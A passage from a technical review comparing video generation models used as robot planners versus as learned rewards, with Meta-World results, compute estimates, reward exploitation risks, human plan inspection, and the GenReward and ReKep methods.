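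*Direct fine-tuning* trains the motion module further on the expert videos. *Subject customisation* uses only 20 still images of the scene. It trains the image part of the generator to link the robot's appearance to a made-up word, which then goes into the prompt.

*Probabilistic adaptation* leaves the large generator unchanged. A small video model, about a fourteenth of its size, learns from the expert videos, and the sampler mixes the two models' predictions at every denoising step. If $\epsilon_s$ is the small model's prediction for a noisy clip $x$ and $\epsilon_g$ the large generator's, the mixture is

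$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_s(x) + \alpha\big[\epsilon_s(x,\ell) + \gamma\,\epsilon_g(x,\ell) - \epsilon_s(x)\big]$$

*Inverse probabilistic adaptation* swaps the models:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_g(x) + \alpha\big[\epsilon_g(x,\ell) + \gamma\,\epsilon_s(x,\ell) - \epsilon_g(x)\big]$$

When $\gamma$ is zero, each formula reduces to ordinary classifier-free guidance with one model. For planning, Luo and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2.5, and $\gamma$ to 0.1 in the first formula (probabilistic adaptation) and 0.5 in the second (the inverse version). The large generator's text-conditioned prediction therefore has a tenth of the small model's weight in the first formula and twice its weight in the second. They suggest that the inverse version works better with new instructions because it relies more on the large generator, while the small model was trained on the wording of only seven tasks.

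### The results on Meta-World

To use a video model as a planner, Luo and colleagues generated eight future frames from the current camera image, decoded the first action with an inverse dynamics model (IDM), executed that action, and then generated a new clip. To use the model as a reward instead, they trained a separate policy for each task with Video-TADPoLe.

Across all nine tasks, the unadapted AnimateDiff succeeded in 39.8% of trials as a reward and 22.2% as a planner. The small model alone succeeded in 30.2% as a reward and 23.7% as a planner. Inverse probabilistic adaptation produced the best reward, with a success rate of 68.3%.

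The next table compares the two uses on five of the tasks: opening and closing a door, opening and closing a window, and closing a drawer. The five-task averages are calculated from the results for each task.

| Model | As reward, nine tasks | As reward, five tasks | As planner, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted AnimateDiff | 39.8% | 52.7% | 40.0% |
| Small model alone | 30.2% | 47.8% | 34.7% |
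| Subject customisation | 44.0% | 72.0% | 29.0% |
| Probabilistic adaptation | 40.2% | 71.8% | 45.3% |
| Inverse probabilistic adaptation | 68.3% | 92.2% | 41.3% |

These five tasks are easier than the other four, on which the best reward averaged about 38%. Every model in the table did better as a reward than as a planner. None opened the door as a planner, while inverse adaptation opened it in 65.6% of trials as a reward. Direct fine-tuning was disappointing in both uses. As a reward it scored 31.0% over the nine tasks, and as a planner it did about as well as the small model.

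A second generator, AnimateLCM, gave similar results. Inverse adaptation reached 65.2% as a reward but averaged well below that as a planner. Its reported gain as a planner over the small model's 23.7% was 24.9%, which makes its average about 30% if the gain is relative and 49% if it is in percentage points.

Luo and colleagues trained each reward policy only three times and tested each planner with five random seeds, and results varied widely between runs. The 65.6% success rate for opening the door has a standard deviation of 56.8 points, which is consistent with two runs that nearly always succeeded and one that never did. Based on the published spreads, the unadapted generator's lead as a reward is between two and three standard errors, while the small model's lead is only about one.

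The two uses also had different advantages. Each reward policy practised its task for 700,000 steps in the simulator. The planner had no practice, but its IDM, a small network, had learned from action-labelled runs of the seven adaptation tasks, some expert and some poor. IRIS showed that an IDM can do badly in unfamiliar layouts even with perfect frames. Without a similar test here, it's unclear how many of the planner's failures came from the generated video and how many from the IDM's decoding.

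The results are therefore good evidence that a video model can supply a useful reward when its own clips are hard to execute, but weak evidence that scoring beats copying in general. The planner used an inverse dynamics model, which is only one way to copy a clip. AnimateDiff also dates from 2023, and current generators produce far better clips, which should help a planner more than a scorer.

Adaptation also worked differently outside Meta-World. On two walking tasks, with a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog, Luo and colleagues tested the models only as rewards. Inverse adaptation had an average return of 90.7, less than the unadapted generator's 103. Subject customisation had the highest return, 146.3, although it was trained on still images.

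### Action labels, practice and computing

Direct scoring needs no action labels, because the agent knows which commands it has just sent. Systems that track objects, such as RIGVid, don't need them either, but a planner with an inverse dynamics model does.

The examples used to adapt the video model itself can be poor. Luo and colleagues repeated the planning test with videos from an agent that took a random action 70% of the time. Inverse adaptation averaged 48.0% on the five tasks in the table, compared with 41.3% with expert videos. The difference is small relative to the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that bad videos are better. The result does suggest that a large generator can supply much of the knowledge about the task, while the small model mainly contributes what the scene looks like.

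Scoring instead requires the robot to practice. At ten steps a second, 700,000 steps would take a real arm more than 19 hours, plus the time to reset the scene after each attempt. Most attempts early in training are bad, which is a serious problem when the arm is handling a full watering can. Scoring is therefore practical mainly in a simulator, which requires building one for the scene. PhysWorld builds its digital twin automatically, but errors in such a reconstruction would carry over to the policy.

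A planner needs only a new prompt to follow a new instruction, while Video-TADPoLe requires training a new policy. But once trained, that policy runs without the generator, whereas Luo and colleagues' planner generates a video for every action.

Counting runs of the network gives a rough idea of when each approach needs less computation. Video-TADPoLe scored windows of eight frames starting every four steps, with two runs per window, which comes to about 350,000 runs over 700,000 steps. The planner took 25 denoising steps per clip, each with two runs, so it needed 50 runs per action. With the unadapted generator, successful attempts at closing the door took 122 actions on average, or about 6,100 runs. Planning would therefore use as many runs as training a policy in fewer than 60 attempts at the same task. This excludes the computation needed to update the policy and simulate its practice.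 A planner would still be better for a household robot that gets a different request each time, but a trained policy could soon require less computation for a factory arm that repeats one task all day. The comparison would be different for a system such as RIGVid, which generates one accepted clip per attempt instead of one per action.

### How good the pictures have to be

A video model used as a planner has to generate the robot and the scene from pure noise, well enough for an inverse dynamics model (IDM) or a tracker to recover the motion. When the same model is used as a scorer, the simulator has already rendered the frames, and the model only has to assess whether they match the instruction.

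Luo and colleagues measured this difference with the *Fréchet video distance*, which compares the statistics of generated and real clips and is lower when they are more alike. On new tasks, the small model's distance was 3,081 when it generated clips from pure noise and 610 when it started from real frames with the amount of added noise used for scoring.

Subject customisation was the worst planner in the table, and its clips of new tasks were still far from real footage, with a distance of 2,316. As a reward, however, it did better than the unadapted generator. It had learned the robot's appearance from still images, which was apparently enough for the generator to apply what it had already learned about motion.

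Realistic-looking video didn't guarantee success in either use. Direct fine-tuning had the lowest distance (915) on new tasks when generating from noise, but it worked poorly as a planner. Luo and colleagues conclude that its clips looked right without showing the motion the instruction called for, much as Zhao and colleagues later found when they fine-tuned Wan on kitchen footage. The small model completed noisy frames more realistically than any other, yet it gave the weakest reward. It could restore the look of a Meta-World scene but had learned too little about what unfamiliar instructions mean.

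### A flawed plan or a flawed score

When a robot copies a generated video, the generator's mistakes become part of the plan. If the model scores the robot's behavior directly instead, an impossible grasp can't enter the plan, because the model only scores events that the simulator allowed.

When the generator is used as a reward, its mistakes affect the score rather than the demonstration. A policy can then exploit the scorer by finding behaviour that earns a high rating without doing the task. From a single camera, for example, a can held in front of a plant may look much like a can held above it. If the generator rates the two equally, the reward doesn't favour the position that waters the plant, and the policy may settle on the wrong one because it is easier to reach.

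Reinforcement learning is good at finding behaviour that scores well but fails, because it makes so many attempts. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 fails but gets a perfect score. A system that generates five clips and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 0.5% chance of generating such a failure. With 1,000 clips, the chance is 63%. A policy in training makes many attempts, and once it finds one that scores well for the wrong reason, training teaches it to repeat that attempt.

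The evidence that policies exploit video-model rewards is still indirect. Wang, Wu and colleagues trained agents with several rewards on a Meta-World task that involves moving a puck between bins. The agent trained with TADPoLe never touched the puck. The one trained with Diffusion Reward grasped it and carried it away from the target. This could be exploitation, but the reward could also have been too vague for the agent to learn the rest of the task. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to plot the learned reward and the true success rate over the same training run. If the policy is exploiting the reward, the reward climbs while success stays flat or falls.

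EVA, from 2026, is a clearer case, although there the generator exploited the score. During long training, its clips got worse while the reward kept rising. The same reward had helped when it was used only to pick the best of four clips. Any imperfect scorer is likely to become misleading when a model is optimized heavily against it, even if it is useful for light selection.

Exploitation of a reward is hardest to notice when nothing else measures success. Luo and colleagues used a reward from their directly fine-tuned model to train a simulated dog to jump. The task had no other reward function, so they judged the result by eye. This would catch a dog that lies still, but it might miss a jump that looks right only from the camera angle used for scoring.

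### Filtering as a mild form of the same optimisation

Copying a clip can still involve a scorer. RIGVid uses a VLM to accept or reject clips, and NovaFlow uses one to choose the best of eight. Both systems search for a video that the VLM rates well, so they can also select one that it rates well for the wrong reason.

RIGVid stops at the first clip whose score passes, so extra tries don't make an accepted clip less trustworthy. A system that always keeps the highest-scoring clip is more exposed to scoring errors, and the risk grows as it generates more clips, because an unusually high score is more likely to include an error that raised it.

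The benefit can also be small. Ajay and colleagues tried two scorers for refining HiP's video plans. One was the classifier that separates real clips from shuffled ones. The other gave higher scores to clips that were likely under both the video model and the IDM, so that the plan would be easy to decode into actions. On unseen block-painting tasks, HiP succeeded in 71.1% of trials without refinement, 72.8% with the classifier and 72.5% with the other scorer. The standard errors were between 1.3 and 1.9 points, so both gains could be due to chance.

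RIGVid's filter helped far more because many of the unfiltered clips were complete failures, which a yes-or-no check can remove. Choosing between several plausible clips is harder, and scoring errors matter more when the clips differ only slightly.

### Looking at the plan before the robot moves

A person can check a generated clip before the agent tries to copy it, and may see that a hand is reaching for the plant instead of the can, or that the spatula ends up beside the pan. Direct scoring offers no similar preview at the start of training, because the agent hasn't yet settled on a way to do the task.

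Previewing the plan is practical with RIGVid, which executes one clip that a person can watch in a few seconds. Luo and colleagues' planner generates a new clip for every action. With inverse adaptation, it took an average of 87 actions to close the door, which is too many clips for a person to review. Closed-loop planning helps the robot react to surprises, but it prevents a person from approving the whole plan in advance. A person could still approve the first clip, and the system could flag later clips that depart from it.

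Inspection also misses many problems. As the AoE experiments showed, an error of a few pixels near the gripper can ruin a clip that looks right to people. The IDM or tracker can also misread an approved clip, so the robot may not do what the clip shows. Checking the decoded path in a digital twin would reveal some of these errors, because it tests the robot's motion directly.

Other properties of the scene don't appear in any picture. A full watering can looks like an empty one if its sides are opaque, and a jammed drawer looks like one that slides freely. A robot would learn more about the jammed drawer from one failed pull than from any inspection of the first clip. *Implicit State Estimation via Video Replanning* (2025) introduces Meta-World tasks with unknown physical parameters, so a robot has to act before it can know which plan will work. Its method adapts the next video plan to what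 happened in earlier attempts, without estimating the parameters explicitly. The method made fewer mistakes when replanning than other video planners, and its later plans were more accurate.

With direct scoring, people can instead inspect the trained policy by running it many times in the simulator before it controls a real arm. This is a stronger test than watching a generated clip, because the behaviour has already been subject to simulated gravity and contact. But it comes later, after the time and compute for training have been spent, and it covers only the situations that somebody thought to try. The simulator can also be wrong, and a policy can learn to depend on the simulator's errors just as it can exploit the reward.

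### Turning a generated video into a reward

Wang, Wu and colleagues combine the two approaches in GenReward, which generates a video of the task and uses it to reward an agent that learns by trial and error. Like NIL, GenReward compares the agent's video with a generated one, but it also uses a goal image and keeps the environment's own reward.

They fine-tune the generator CogVideoX on robot videos, then prompt it for a goal video. Part of the generator is an encoder that compresses clips, and GenReward uses it on 16 frames from the goal video and 16 from the agent's recent history. If $z^{\text{goal}}$ and $z$ are the two encodings, the first reward is their cosine similarity:

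$$r^{\text{video}} = \frac{z \cdot z^{\text{goal}}}{\|z\|\,\|z^{\text{goal}}\|}$$

For the second reward, CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, picks the frame of the goal video that best matches the instruction. GenReward uses this frame as a goal image. A further network learns from the agent's experience to estimate how likely the agent is to reach a given state after taking a given action, and the reward $r^{\text{FB}}$ is its estimate for the goal image. Because this term depends on the action as well as the picture, it can favour a movement that leads towards the goal before the camera shows any progress. The total is

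$$r = \alpha\, r^{\text{video}} + \beta\, r^{\text{FB}} + r^{\text{env}}$$

where $r^{\text{env}}$ is the reward that comes with the benchmark, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. GenReward adds the two new terms only once every 128 steps, so twice in each 256-step attempt.

On five of the harder Meta-World tasks, Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether adding GenReward to the benchmark's hand-written dense reward improved on that reward alone, using the same learning algorithm. The average return rose from 398 to 822 for moving an object between bins, from 193 to 582 for lifting one out of a hole, and from 154 to 814 for placing one on a shelf. Because both agents received the hand-written reward, the experiment shows that a generated video can help an agent that already has a reward function, but not that the video can replace that function, as it would have to for a robot given only an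 instruction. In their main experiments, they also fine-tuned the generator on expert videos, although they say that the method can work without this step.

GenReward can fail in the same ways as both copying and scoring. The agent learns to pursue the wrong outcome if the goal video shows one, and even when the video is right, the agent can find a way to resemble it without doing the task. Suppose the goal video shows the agent's own scene, and the matching background accounts for 95% of the squared length of each encoding. Even if the robot's part of the two encodings has nothing in common, the cosine similarity is 0.95. An agent that does nothing useful would then score almost as well as one that succeeds, leaving only a small difference in reward to learn from. This may be part of the reason GenReward has a second reward, since Wang, Wu and colleagues found the video-level reward insufficient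 by itself.

### Writing an objective without a video

A pretrained model can also supply an objective without generating or scoring any video. ReKep, which did worse than RIGVid, does this by having a VLM write constraints for a solver. This approach involves no trial and error, and the objective is short enough for a person to read.

Patel and colleagues describe one of ReKep's attempts at pouring from a watering can. The vision-language model chose a point at which to grasp the can. For the carrying stage, the plan kept a point representing the spout above a point on the plant. For the pouring stage, the spout also had to stay above another reference point, which was meant to make the can tilt. The robot failed when it carried out the resulting motion. A video of the same task shows the grasp, route and tilt together, so the system doesn't have to express each one as a relation between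 points.

ReKep's keypoints were in reasonable places in the sweeping task, and its attempts succeeded. This supports the view that most of ReKep's problems came from poorly placed keypoints, not from writing constraints.

The comparison between RIGVid and ReKep doesn't test direct scoring. ReKep's VLM describes a goal before the robot moves and never rates the robot's behaviour, and it is a different model from the one that made RIGVid's clips. A fair test would use the same current generator for both methods, tracking objects in its clips to copy their motion and running its network on the agent's frames to score them. Kling's users can't run its network themselves, but open models such as Wan 2.2 would work. They are far stronger than the AnimateDiff model used for the 2025 results.
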